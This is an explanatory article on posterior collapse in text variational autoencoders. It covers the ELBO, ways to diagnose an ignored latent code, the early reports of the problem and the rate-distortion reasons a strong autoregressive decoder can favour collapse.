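# Why text VAEs with strong autoregressive decoders ignore the latent code, and the remedies

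## Text VAEs and how to tell whether the latent code is used

A variational autoencoder (VAE) for text is a language model made of two neural networks. The encoder turns a sentence into a short vector of numbers called the latent code, and the decoder reconstructs the sentence from that code. Training often ends in posterior collapse, where the code is random noise unrelated to the sentence and the decoder predicts each word only from the words before it, as an ordinary language model would.

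Detecting whether a text VAE ignores its latent code is difficult. The KL term, a penalty in the training objective and the obvious number to check, can be large in a model whose code is useless. The full objective is also a poor guide to how well such a model fits text.

### Predicting a sentence word by word

A language model assigns a probability to a sentence x made of words x₁, x₂, …, x_T. The usual way is to multiply the probabilities of the successive words, each given all the earlier ones:

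p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A model of this form is autoregressive. The formula is the chain rule of probability, which assumes nothing about which words depend on which, so a flexible enough network can in principle represent any distribution over sentences without a latent code. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018) write in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* that such models are already so good that anyone adding a latent variable needs "a very good reason".

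Most work on collapse uses an LSTM (long short-term memory network) as the decoder. It processes the sentence one word at a time and updates a vector, the hidden state, using learned gates that control how much of the old state it keeps at each step. A final layer converts the hidden state into a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

During training, the decoder of a text VAE receives the true previous words. To predict the sixth word, it gets the actual first five from the corpus, even if it would have predicted different ones. It continues from its own output only when it generates new text. The correct prefix it sees in training often leaves little about the next word for the latent code to supply.

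The standard score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), −log p(x), averaged over held-out sentences. It is measured in nats, units of information based on the natural logarithm; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the NLL per word. Lower is better for both. A 20-word sentence with an NLL of 100 nats has 5 nats per word and a perplexity of e⁵, about 148, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 148 words. Saving one nat on that sentence lowers the perplexity only to about 141, so a code that holds a few nats will barely change this score.

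### Adding a latent code

Much of the later work follows the design in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015), which uses an LSTM for both the encoder and the decoder. The encoder reads the whole sentence, and from its final state the model computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of the code. These define a Gaussian distribution, q(z|x), over possible codes for the sentence.

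The model then samples one code z from that distribution by drawing noise ε from a standard Gaussian and setting z = μ + σε. Kingma and Welling (2013), who introduced the VAE in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, wrote the sample this way because z then varies smoothly with μ and σ, so the decoder's error signal can pass back through the sampling step and train the encoder.

The decoder LSTM takes the code and predicts the words in order, so each factor in the product above becomes p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z). *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) used a 32-dimensional code in its experiments. The code set the decoder's initial hidden state and was also part of its input at every word. To generate a new sentence, one drops the encoder, draws a code from a fixed distribution called the prior, p(z), and runs the decoder.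 The prior is normally a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension.

Text VAEs add a latent code because a word-by-word model has no explicit representation of the sentence as a whole. Bowman and colleagues hoped the code would capture properties such as topic, style and broad syntax, so that a user could control them by choosing or editing the code. A code for the whole sentence should also help fill a gap in the middle of a sentence, where a model that runs in one direction makes poor use of the words after the gap.

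Another attraction of text VAEs is interpolation, which means decoding points along the straight line between the codes of two sentences. An ordinary autoencoder, which maps each sentence to a single point and has no prior, does this badly. The one Bowman and colleagues tested produced "horses are to buy any groceries" between a sentence about shopping and one about horses. A VAE's sampling noise spreads each sentence over a region of the code space, and its objective pushes those regions towards the prior, so points in between should also decode to something sensible.

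### The training objective in two forms

Ideally one would train the model to maximise log p(x). With a latent code, p(x) is an average over every possible code, ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz, and no closed formula exists for that integral when an LSTM sits inside it. VAE training maximises a lower bound in its place, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here E is the average over codes sampled from the encoder's distribution q(z|x), so the first term is the average log-probability of rebuilding the sentence from its own code. The second term, called the KL term or sometimes the rate, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. The KL divergence between two distributions q and p is the average of log(q/p) over samples from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical.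 A code specific to its sentence helps reconstruction, but it requires the encoder's distribution to differ from the prior, and each nat of KL divergence lowers the ELBO by one nat.

For a Gaussian encoder and a standard Gaussian prior the KL term has an exact formula, summed over the dimensions of the code:

KL per dimension = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the formula gives ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 0.82 nats. Moving the mean away from 0 accounts for 0.5 of that, and narrowing the distribution accounts for the other 0.32. The KL divergence is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. If the encoder outputs those values for every sentence, the latent code carries no information about the sentence.

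The second form of the ELBO comes from Bayes' rule. The decoder and the prior together imply a distribution over the codes that could have produced a given sentence, p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x). This is the true posterior, and the encoder's distribution is an approximation to it. Rearranged for p(x), the rule gives log p(x) = log p(x|z) + log p(z) − log p(z|x) for any code z. Averaging both sides over the encoder's distribution, and adding and subtracting log q(z|x), yields:

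ELBO(x) = log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

Since the divergence cannot be negative, the ELBO cannot exceed log p(x). As Kingma and Welling explain in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), the divergence measures both the encoder's error and the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood. This form also shows more clearly than the first that, for a fixed decoder, the best encoder is the one that matches the true posterior, whether or not that posterior is informative. If the true posterior equals the prior for every x, so does the best encoder's distribution, and the latent code carries no information about x.

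### What collapse means

He et al. define posterior collapse as the state in which q(z|x) = p(z|x) = p(z) for every sentence x. This definition contains two conditions, and either can fail while the other holds.

He and colleagues distinguish two kinds of collapse. In inference collapse, the encoder's distribution equals the prior, so the encoder returns the same distribution for every sentence. In model collapse, the true posterior equals the prior. (The term "model collapse" now also has an unrelated meaning, the decay of models trained on the output of other models.) By Bayes' rule, p(z|x) equals p(z) exactly when p(x|z) equals p(x). Under model collapse, therefore, the probability the decoder assigns to a sentence doesn't depend on the code, and the decoder acts as an ordinary language model.

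If the encoder still produces a distinct code for each sentence but the decoder ignores it, the true posterior equals the prior, and the second form of the ELBO reduces to log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)). Training can then drive the KL term to zero without any loss in reconstruction. In the opposite case, the decoder would respond to an informative code, but the encoder supplies only noise. He and colleagues introduced the terms for these two cases to describe states in the middle of training. Whether the encoder or the decoder fails first matters a good deal for explaining why collapse happens.

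### The KL term, mutual information and active units

Researchers usually report the KL term averaged over a held-out set. If it is zero, the encoder has collapsed and no further check is needed. A positive value is much less conclusive, as *ELBO surgery* (Hoffman and Johnson, 2016) shows by splitting the term in two.

Pool the encoder's distributions for all the sentences in a dataset and call the resulting mixture q(z), the aggregate posterior. It describes where the codes of the whole dataset lie. For any sentence and code, the log-ratio inside the KL term splits into log[q(z|x)/q(z)] plus log[q(z)/p(z)]. Averaging over codes and sentences gives:

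average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

I(x; z), the mutual information between sentence and code, measures how much the code reveals about which sentence was encoded. It is zero when all sentences share one distribution over codes, and it cannot exceed log N for a dataset of N sentences. The other term measures how far the distribution of codes, pooled over all sentences, is from the prior, not how well the codes distinguish sentences.

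The KL term can be large even when the latent code carries no information about the sentence. If the encoder returns μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 in all 32 dimensions for every sentence, the KL term is 32 × 0.82, or about 26 nats. But every sentence has the same distribution over codes, so the mutual information is zero and all 26 nats come from the second term, the KL divergence between the aggregate posterior and the prior.

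Real models fall somewhere in between. Hoffman and Johnson trained VAEs on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, for which log N is about 11.0 nats. With a 10-dimensional code, the average KL was 19.17 nats, of which 10.82 was mutual information and 8.35 was mismatch with the prior. With 20 dimensions, the KL rose to 20.2 but the mutual information fell to 10.67. Nearly half of the KL term was mismatch with the prior, even though these codes were plainly in use.

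He and colleagues tracked all three quantities while training a text VAE on Yelp reviews. They used KL annealing, a schedule that starts with a low weight on the KL term and raises it to 1. Early in the run, the KL term rose while the mutual information stayed small, so someone watching only the KL term would have wrongly concluded that the model was using the code. By the end of training, the model had fully collapsed.

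*Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) derives an input-conditional version of this split for latent variables in language models.

Mutual information is the better measure, but estimates of it are not fully reliable. The aggregate posterior is a mixture over the whole dataset, so in practice researchers approximate it from a sample, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is biased. On images of handwritten characters, they trained four models with different fixed weights on the KL term. The KL values were 69.6, 44.9, 25.4 and 10.0 nats, yet the mutual information estimates were 3.89, 3.91, 3.93 and 3.84, which suggests that the estimate has a ceiling. If the approximate aggregate averages over n inputs, including the one under test, it can never be smaller than q(z|x)/n, so the estimate can never exceed log n, which is 3.91 for n = 50. The text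 estimates in the same paper may have a similar limit, since none exceeds 3.3. Values near zero, like those in the Yelp run, are far below any such limit and are more trustworthy than differences between models that all score around 3.

*Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017) proves that the mutual information is at least the entropy of the data minus the average reconstruction loss. The average KL is an upper bound on it, because the other term in the split cannot be negative. The lower bound is hard to apply to real text, whose entropy nobody knows exactly, but it explains why a reconstruction loss clearly below that of a good plain language model is a sign that the code carries information about the text.

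A cruder measure is the number of active units, from *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov, 2015). A dimension of the code is active if the mean that the encoder outputs for it has a variance above 0.01 across the dataset. Results from the paper's image models support this threshold. The variances fell into two widely separated groups, and removing the inactive dimensions changed the test log-likelihood by less than 0.06 nats.

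Counting active units detects the constant encoder described above, which scores zero because its means never vary, but it doesn't measure how much information each dimension carries. A dimension that only just clears the threshold, with σ close to 1, carries about ½ ln(1.01), or 0.005 nats. On Yelp, one setting that He and colleagues tested averaged 3.8 active units but only 0.1 nats of mutual information, so the latent code carried almost no information about the text.

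Even a reliable estimate of mutual information shows only that the code helps identify the sentence. The code could do that by recording the topic, or by recording the first word and the length.

### Why the ELBO is not the likelihood

For a plain language model, we can compute the NLL exactly by multiplying the word probabilities and taking the negative logarithm. For a VAE, the integral over the latent code makes this impractical. The negative ELBO is easy to compute, but the second form above shows that it overstates the NLL by exactly the encoder's error. Bowman and colleagues compared their VAE's negative ELBO directly with the plain language model's exact NLL, and noted that this could put the VAE at a disadvantage.

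The usual remedy is importance sampling. Draw k codes z₁, …, z_k from the encoder, weight each by how much more or less likely it is under the prior than under the encoder, and average:

log p(x) ≈ log [ (1/k) Σᵢ p(x|zᵢ) p(zᵢ) / q(zᵢ|x) ]

With k = 1, the expected value of this estimate is the ELBO. Burda and colleagues proved that the expected value never falls as k grows, and that it approaches log p(x) if the weights are bounded. They used 5,000 samples per test image; He and colleagues used 500.

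The choice can determine which model scores best. The figures below are averages over five training runs from He and colleagues' experiments on the Yahoo text corpus. The second VAE was trained with KL annealing and with extra encoder updates early in training.

| Model | Negative ELBO | Estimated NLL | KL term | Mutual information | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM language model | – | 328.0 (exact) | – | – | – |
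| VAE, ordinary training | 329.1 | 329.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| VAE, extra encoder updates and annealing | 328.4 | 326.7 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 15 |

The plain LSTM beats the better VAE by 0.4 nats if the VAE is scored by its negative ELBO, but loses by 1.3 nats if the VAE is scored by its estimated likelihood. The two scores differ by 1.7 nats for the VAE that uses its code and by only 0.1 for the collapsed one. This is because the true posterior in a collapsed model is the prior, which a Gaussian encoder can match exactly. Once the decoder depends on the code, the true posterior can take shapes that the encoder only approximates. Using the ELBO as the likelihood estimate therefore penalises models that have avoided collapse.

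Importance sampling with finitely many samples underestimates log p(x) on average, and it works poorly when the latent code has many dimensions. He and colleagues repeated their evaluation with ten random seeds and found almost no variation, which shows that the estimate is stable but not that it is unbiased. Since the VAE's likelihood is underestimated and the LSTM's is exact, the VAE's 1.3-nat lead in the table is, if anything, too small.

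## The first reports of ignored latent codes

The collapsed VAE in that table repeated a result that Bowman and colleagues had described in 2015. They did the work at Google and published it at CoNLL 2016.

### What Bowman and colleagues built

The model was the one described in the previous section, with a single-layer LSTM encoder and decoder and a Gaussian code. It was trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard English benchmark for language models, using one sampled code per sentence at each step.

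Bowman and colleagues found that plain training failed "except in vanishingly rare cases". By the end of most runs with most settings, the encoder returned the prior for every sentence, so the KL term was zero and the decoder performed as well as an ordinary LSTM language model.

They tried feeding the code to the decoder at every word, using a different formula for the variance, and putting extra feedforward layers between the code and the two LSTMs. None of these changes made much difference, but the model with extra layers learned only if they were highway layers, whose gates can pass an input through unchanged.

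Bowman and colleagues also tried encoders with richer distributions than a single Gaussian. One drew the code in several steps, in the style of the image generator DRAW. Another used normalizing flows, which pass a Gaussian sample through a chain of invertible functions to give it a more complicated distribution. Neither brought significant gains. If the Gaussian's poor fit to the true posterior were the main obstacle, a more flexible encoder ought to have helped. But they reported no figures for these trials, so the results suggest that a more flexible encoder is not an easy fix but don't rule out poor fit as the main obstacle.

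"Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space" attributes ignored latent codes to the decoder learning to predict from the earlier words before the code becomes useful. After that, almost no error signal passes between decoder and encoder. The paper's proposed remedies are KL annealing and word dropout, which hides a random share of the earlier words from the decoder during training.

### The Penn Treebank comparison

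With these remedies they trained VAEs that used the code, and they compared them with LSTM language models in two settings. The decoder received the earlier words as usual in the first setting and none of them in the second. Without a code, such an "inputless" decoder can condition only on the number of words produced so far, so it can do little more than reproduce overall word frequencies.

| Decoder | Model | Training NLL | Test NLL | KL term (included in the NLL) |
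|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives earlier words | LSTM language model | 100 | 100 | – |
| Receives earlier words | VAE | 98 | 101 | 2 |
| Receives no earlier words | LSTM language model | 135 | 135 | – |
| Receives no earlier words | VAE | 120 | 125 | 15 |

Subtracting the KL term from the VAE's test loss gives its reconstruction loss. With the ordinary decoder this is 99 nats, 1 lower than the loss of a language model with the same decoder, but the KL term is 2 nats, so the VAE is 1 nat worse overall. With the inputless decoder the reconstruction loss is 110 nats, 25 lower than the language model's loss, and the KL term is 15 nats, so the VAE is 10 nats better overall and perplexity falls from over 600 to 380.

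A code of 15 nats can reduce the reconstruction loss by 25 nats because one fact about a sentence, such as its topic, helps predict many of its words. Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs* that a piece of information adds to the KL term once, but the model can use it at every later position. An ordinary LSTM decoder can infer the topic from the first few words without the code, which leaves the code much less to add.

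A KL term of two nats is enough to sort sentences into about seven equally common groups, and one of 15 nats is enough for about three million. Part of each KL term may come from mismatch with the prior, so these counts are upper limits. Still, the 25-nat saving would be impossible if the code carried no information about the sentence.

The code became useful, but the inputless VAE scored 125 on the test set, 25 nats worse than a plain LSTM that receives the earlier words.

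The VAE's one-nat deficit in the ordinary setting is weak evidence that a latent code hurts. The VAE's 101 nats is an upper bound on its negative log-likelihood, while the language model's 100 is exact. If the bound were loose by 1.7 nats, as in the Yahoo table, the VAE would be ahead. With inputless decoders, the VAE's score is also an upper bound, so its true advantage is at least 10 nats.

The VAE in the ordinary setting was also atypical, because Bowman and colleagues limited their hyperparameter search to VAEs with a non-trivial KL term. They wanted to know whether using the code would help on this task. They write that training "without both word dropout and cost annealing" reliably gave a KL term of zero and the same score as the language model. That wording leaves open whether one remedy alone would have been enough.

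The two models in the ordinary setting differ in more than the code. Automatic tuning, with 200 runs of ten hours each, gave the VAE an LSTM state of 191 numbers and the language model one of 337. Both used word dropout in training, with the VAE keeping 62% of the earlier words and the language model 66%. Given these differences, a gap of one nat can't be attributed to the code. The tuned size of the code, 13 dimensions with the ordinary decoder and 111 with the inputless one, is more informative.

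Even with the inputless decoder, they never trained a model whose KL term was larger than its reconstruction cost. They concluded that learning simple local statistics is much easier than using a code, and that the encoder will store only what those statistics cannot describe well. The table supports the general direction of this claim, since the code held more information when the decoder could not see earlier words. But it doesn't show that *local* statistics in particular are what matters, because removing every earlier word also removes the long-range context that an LSTM can carry through a sentence.

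### Speech, music, dialogue and documents

Other researchers were adding latent variables to recurrent networks at the same time. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (Chen, Kingma and colleagues, 2016) cited six such papers, including the one by Bowman and colleagues, as cases where the autoregressive part of the model explained all the structure and the latent variables went unused. That overstates what some of the six report.

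The closest match is a dialogue model. In *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues*, Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2016) gave each utterance its own latent variable, with a prior that depended on the conversation so far. They trained the model on about 750,000 Twitter conversations and 500,000 from an Ubuntu technical support channel. To make it use its latent variables, they borrowed both of Bowman's remedies, hiding 25% of the decoder's words and raising the KL weight from 0 to 1 over the first 60,000 or 75,000 training batches. When the preceding conversation was short, human judges preferred its replies to those of the same architecture without latent variables by 42% to 32%, with the rest undecided.

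*Sequential Neural Models with Stochastic Layers* (Fraccaro, Sønderby and colleagues, 2016) reports a related problem in speech modeling. The model has a latent variable at every time step and a deterministic recurrent network whose state both the prior and the encoder use. During training, the KL term could become small because the encoder mostly used that shared state to match the prior and made little use of the later audio. This is an inference collapse, as described in the previous section, or the beginning of one.

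They fixed this by making the encoder learn only a correction to the prior's predicted mean. On Blizzard, a corpus of 300 hours of speech from one speaker, this raised the lower bound on the log-likelihood of half a second of audio from 10,991 to 11,991 (higher is better). They also raised the KL weight gradually from 0.2 to 1, which they called "fundamental" in all their speech experiments.

A similar failure occurred with class labels. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Autoencoder for Semi-supervised Text Classification*, found that a VAE design that could learn image classes from partly labelled data failed on text when the decoder was a standard LSTM. They attributed the failure to the decoder, which must respond differently to different labels for the method to work. Feeding the label to the decoder at every word solved the problem. Bowman and colleagues had seen little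 benefit from doing the same with the latent code, but a label has a fixed meaning from the start, while a code has none until the encoder learns to give it one.

The other two papers on Chen's list do not report an ignored code. In *Variational Recurrent Auto-Encoders*, Fabius and van Amersfoort (2014) used the same layout as Bowman's model, with one code per sequence, to model eight video game tunes. Short passages from the same tune tended to have codes close together, so the codes carried information. They may have avoided the problem because their decoder was a simple recurrent network without an LSTM's gates and their data set was tiny. They noted, however, that the choice of optimiser was "vital" for learning a useful representation.

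Chung, Kastner and colleagues (2015), in *A Recurrent Latent Variable Model for Sequential Data*, reported large gains from latent variables. Their network models raw audio in frames of 200 samples, with a latent variable for each frame. With a single Gaussian output, which treats the samples in a frame as independent, a plain recurrent network reached a log-likelihood of 3,539 on the Blizzard speech dataset, and the version with latent variables reached about 9,516. A more flexible output, a mixture of Gaussians, raised the plain network's log-likelihood to 7,413 and closed much of the gap. On handwriting, the best model with latent variables reached 1,384, against 1,358 for the plain network with the mixture output.

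In these results, as in the Penn Treebank table, latent variables help most where the rest of the model describes the data badly. But the design doesn't guarantee that the network will use them. *Benchmarking Generative Latent Variable Models for Speech* (2022) points out that the recurrent state also receives the previous output directly, so the network can learn to bypass part or all of the latent variable.

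Document models avoided the problem by ignoring word order. Miao, Yu and Blunsom (2015), in *Neural Variational Inference for Text Processing*, trained a VAE that treats a document as a bag of words. Much like the inputless decoder, its decoder generates each word independently given the code, so the model can only capture relationships between words through the code. With a 50-dimensional code, it reached a perplexity of 836 on a collection of newsgroup posts, compared with 896 for an autoregressive document model of the same size.

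Miao and colleagues updated the encoder and the decoder in alternation, holding one fixed while they trained the other, and gave no reason. Bowman and colleagues guessed that this might be a way around the difficulties they had met themselves. A more ordinary explanation is that alternating between the two sets of parameters is close to expectation maximisation, a long-established way to fit models with unobserved variables. Moreover, a decoder that generates words independently can hardly model text without the code.

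Image VAEs had seemed free of the problem for the same reason. Kingma and Welling's image decoder predicts each pixel independently given the code, and Bowman and colleagues argued that the model therefore has to use the code to reach a good likelihood. Chen and colleagues add that a pixel in a real image is hardly ever independent of all the others, so such a VAE has to put nearly everything into the code and reconstructs its input almost exactly. Bowman and colleagues also pointed to then-recent image generators with LSTM decoders that did well without a latent code. Together with the results from the inputless text decoder, this suggests that the strength of the decoder matters more than whether the data are images or text.

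### How the failure got its name

Bowman and colleagues had no name for the problem and discussed it under the heading "Optimization challenges", a phrase other papers also used for a while. The phrase implies that a good solution with an informative code exists but training fails to find it.

Chen and colleagues considered that diagnosis incomplete. They argued that with a strong enough decoder, the best solution would usually ignore the code even if optimisation were perfect. They called this "information preference", meaning that the decoder models whatever it can without the code and only the rest goes into the code.

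The name that lasted, "posterior collapse", doesn't imply a cause. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) used it for latent variables that are ignored when the decoder is a powerful autoregressive model. The paper introduced the VQ-VAE, a relative of the VAE with discrete codes. In 2018 Kim and colleagues applied the term to Bowman's earlier observation, and in 2019 Razavi and colleagues listed "optimisation challenges", "information preference" and "posterior collapse" as three names for the same phenomenon.

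Work on text generation often named the problem after the KL term. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) kept Bowman's heading but described the KL term as "vanishing to zero". *A Stable Variational Autoencoder for Text Modelling* (2019) uses both "latent variable collapse" and "KL collapse", and *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) refers to the "KL-vanishing problem" in dialogue models. The KL names describe what a researcher sees on the training curve, so they fit a collapsed encoder well, but not a useless code with a positive KL term.

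The term "posterior collapse" can also mislead readers into thinking that the distribution over codes shrinks to a single point, as *Learning to Drop Out* (2022) warns, especially since a working VAE usually has posteriors narrower than the prior. The distribution actually spreads out until it matches the prior, so the paper proposes "posterior dispersion" or "posterior ignorance" as clearer names.

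## Why the training objective can favour ignoring the code

Chen and colleagues argued that even perfect optimisation would usually produce a model that ignores the code. They reasoned that an autoregressive decoder can fit the data without the code, and that a decoder that does use it incurs a penalty in the training objective whenever the encoder only approximates the true posterior.

### What the decoder can do alone

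The chain rule factors the probability of a text into the probability of each token given the tokens before it, without using the latent code z. Recurrent networks are universal function approximators, so a large enough LSTM can approximate each factor as closely as desired. In theory, a large enough decoder without a code could therefore match the likelihood of any VAE that uses one.

*Learning to Drop Out* describes a collapsed model as one in which each word is nearly independent of z given the earlier words. On this reading, the common description of autoregressive decoders as "too powerful" means that they get too much information for each prediction from the earlier words.

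The information in a code adds up along the sentence in the same way as the log-probabilities do:

I(x; z) = Σₜ I(xₜ; z | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each term measures how much information the code adds about a word once the earlier words are known. So a code that holds k nats of information can lower the reconstruction loss of a perfect autoregressive decoder by at most k nats in total. With Bowman's inputless decoder, the code could lower the reconstruction loss by more than the KL term only because the decoder did not receive the earlier words as input.

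### Sending a sentence in two parts

For the second claim, Chen and colleagues treated the VAE as a way to compress data. A sender can transmit an outcome of probability p in about −ln p nats. The average message length can't fall below the entropy of the data, H(data), however good the model.

A VAE suggests a message in two parts. The sender picks a latent code z for the sentence, transmits it at a cost of −log p(z), and then transmits the sentence given the code at a cost of −log p(x|z). The average length is:

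naive length = E[−log p(z) − log p(x|z)]

This is wasteful because many values of z could be used to send the same sentence, and the sender's choice among them can carry information. Bits-back coding, a technique from the early 1990s, uses that choice to transmit part of a second message.

*Lossless Compression with Latent Variable Models* (2021) sets out the procedure. The sender has some other data waiting, in the form of random-looking bits. A decompressor built for the distribution q(z|x) turns random bits into a sample from q(z|x), so the sender feeds it some of the waiting bits and uses the z that comes out. The sender then compresses z under the prior and x under the decoder, and transmits both. The receiver recovers z, then x. Now that the receiver has x, it can run the same encoder, compute q(z|x), and compress z under that distribution, which gives back the waiting bits. Those bits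 travelled free, so their length comes off the bill:

bits-back length = E[log q(z|x) − log p(z) − log p(x|z)] = −ELBO(x)

If an encoder returns μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 for a sentence, and the code z is rounded to the nearest 0.01, sending z under the standard Gaussian prior takes 6.15 nats on average. The receiver can recover an average of 5.33 nats from the random bits used to sample z. The difference, 0.82 nats, is the KL term. Finer rounding increases both amounts equally, so the difference stays the same.

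Maximising the ELBO is therefore the same as minimising the length of a real message. Replacing the ELBO by its second form, log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), gives the inequality on which the argument turns:

expected length ≥ H(data) + E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))]

The sender's average message length is the entropy of the data plus the encoder's error. If the decoder fits the data perfectly and ignores z, the true posterior equals the prior. The encoder can match it exactly by returning μ = 0 and σ = 1, so the error is zero and the total is H(data), the minimum possible. If the decoder uses z, the true posterior differs from the prior, and the total is higher unless the encoder can match that posterior exactly. Chen and colleagues noted that no existing method eliminated this error, and they expected it to remain significant for most practical models.

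This is why anything the decoder can model "locally" stays out of the code, a tendency Chen and colleagues named "information preference". For an LSTM decoder, "locally" covers everything it can infer from the sentence so far, including long-range patterns. The same rule applies to weak decoders. If one word of a sentence is random and unrelated to all the others, a decoder that predicts words independently loses nothing by leaving it out of the code. Chen and colleagues used this preference to choose what the code would hold, by limiting an image decoder to a small window of neighbouring pixels.

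In the Yahoo experiments by He and colleagues, using the code raised the log-likelihood by 1.3 nats over the plain LSTM, but encoder error lowered the ELBO by 1.7 nats. A collapsed VAE with a decoder as good as the plain LSTM would therefore have had a better ELBO.

### A corpus of two sentences

A corpus of two equally likely sentences, "a a" and "b b", is enough to illustrate the argument. Its entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so no model can have a lower average loss per sentence.

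An autoregressive decoder without a code gives "a" and "b" probability ½ each as the first word, for a loss of 0.69 nats. The second word always repeats the first, so it adds no loss and the total stays at 0.69. A decoder that predicts the two words independently, also without a code, loses 0.69 nats on each word, or 1.39 in total. It puts half its probability on "a b" and "b a", which never occur.

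Now add a one-dimensional code in which positive values mean "a" and negative values mean "b". An ideal encoder would return the positive half of the prior for "a a" and the negative half for "b b", giving a KL term of ln 2 (0.69 nats) and a reconstruction loss of zero. The independent decoder's total loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69 nats, because the code determines both words. The autoregressive decoder could already predict the second word from the first, so the code removes only the 0.69 nats of loss on the first word. The KL term adds the same amount back, so using the code can at best match the loss of ignoring it.

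A Gaussian encoder can't return half a Gaussian. If it returns two mirror-image Gaussians, the independent decoder does best with means of about ±0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.51. The KL term is then 0.68 nats and the reconstruction loss is 0.23, for a total of 0.91, which is worse than the ideal but far better than ignoring the code. With the same encoder, the autoregressive decoder has a reconstruction loss of 0.11 and a total of 0.79, which is worse than ignoring the code.

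| Decoder | No code | Code from a Gaussian encoder | Code from an ideal encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts words independently | 1.39 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Autoregressive | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

*Average cost in nats (negative ELBO); the lowest possible value is 0.69.*

No other choice of Gaussians would let the autoregressive decoder tie. The average KL term is the mutual information plus the divergence of the aggregate posterior q(z) from the prior, as Hoffman and Johnson showed. The reconstruction loss is at least the entropy minus the mutual information. When we add the two, the mutual information cancels:

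average negative ELBO ≥ H(data) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

*Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) treats the two parts of the KL term as separate goals, compressing the data and keeping the codes consistent with the prior. Lower reconstruction loss can fully offset the first part but not the second, so a model that uses the code can only match one that ignores it if q(z) equals the prior. With two equally likely sentences, q(z) is the average of two Gaussians, which is Gaussian only if the two are identical. Matching the prior therefore leaves the code unable to distinguish the sentences, so collapse is the only optimum for this corpus.

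The penalty depends on the shape of the prior. In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi, Poole and colleagues prove that the best prior for a given encoder is its own aggregate posterior. If we replaced the Gaussian prior in the example with the average of the encoder's two Gaussians, the autoregressive decoder could use the code and match the 0.69 it gets by ignoring it, but could not do better.

The penalty can also be very small. With means at ±0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.71, the code carries about a third of a nat and the autoregressive total is 0.70, which is 0.01 above the optimum. In a large corpus, the average of many narrow Gaussians with well-spread means can come very close to a standard Gaussian, so the penalty could be small even for a code that carries a lot of information. When the penalty is small, the ELBO is nearly the same for solutions that use the code and solutions that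 ignore it.

### Many solutions with the same ELBO

Alemi, Poole and colleagues describe each model by two numbers. The rate R is the average KL term and the distortion D is the average reconstruction loss, so the negative ELBO is R + D. If we could choose the encoder, decoder and prior freely, we could reach every point on the line R + D = H(data). At one end, the auto-decoding limit, the rate is zero and the decoder models the data without the code. At the other, the auto-encoding limit, the distortion is zero and the code holds the entire input. In the two-sentence corpus, these ends are (R, D) = (0, 0.69) and (0.69, 0). Every point on the line has the same ELBO and the same likelihood.

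In an experiment on artificial data, a hidden binary variable took one value 70% of the time and the other 30%, and each value produced a noisy number that fell into one of 30 bins. The observed bin revealed 0.5 nats about the hidden variable. The model had a discrete code with 30 possible values and was flexible enough either to ignore the code or to encode the data fully. Training on the ELBO reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly, with a rate of 0.0002 nats. Training the same model to minimise distortion at a target rate of 0.5 nats reproduced the data equally well, with a rate of 0.4999 nats. Its codes formed two clusters that held about 70% and 30% of the probability and matched the hidden variable. Dozens of random initialisations gave essentially the same results.

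The experiment shows that a perfect fit to the data doesn't determine what the code contains. It is less clear why ELBO training ended near zero every time, since an exact tie gives no reason to prefer values near zero. Small encoder errors like those in the two-sentence example could explain this, and so could the path training takes, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

Real networks can't reach every point on the line. For a given architecture, the best achievable pairs of rate and distortion form a curve above it, and the ELBO is highest at the point on the curve where one more nat of rate reduces distortion by exactly one nat. If even the first nat of rate reduces distortion by less than one nat, and later nats do no better, the best point is R = 0. The location of the best point depends sensitively on the relative strengths of the encoder, the decoder and the prior. The Penn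 Treebank table gives a rough example of the exchange between rate and distortion, since two nats of KL lowered the reconstruction loss by about one nat with the ordinary decoder.

*Fixing a Broken ELBO* also traces this curve for images of handwritten digits, using twelve combinations of encoder, decoder and prior. The results below are for one combination, with an autoregressive PixelCNN++ decoder and a flexible learned prior, at four weights on the KL term.

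| Weight on the KL term | Rate | Distortion | Negative ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 |

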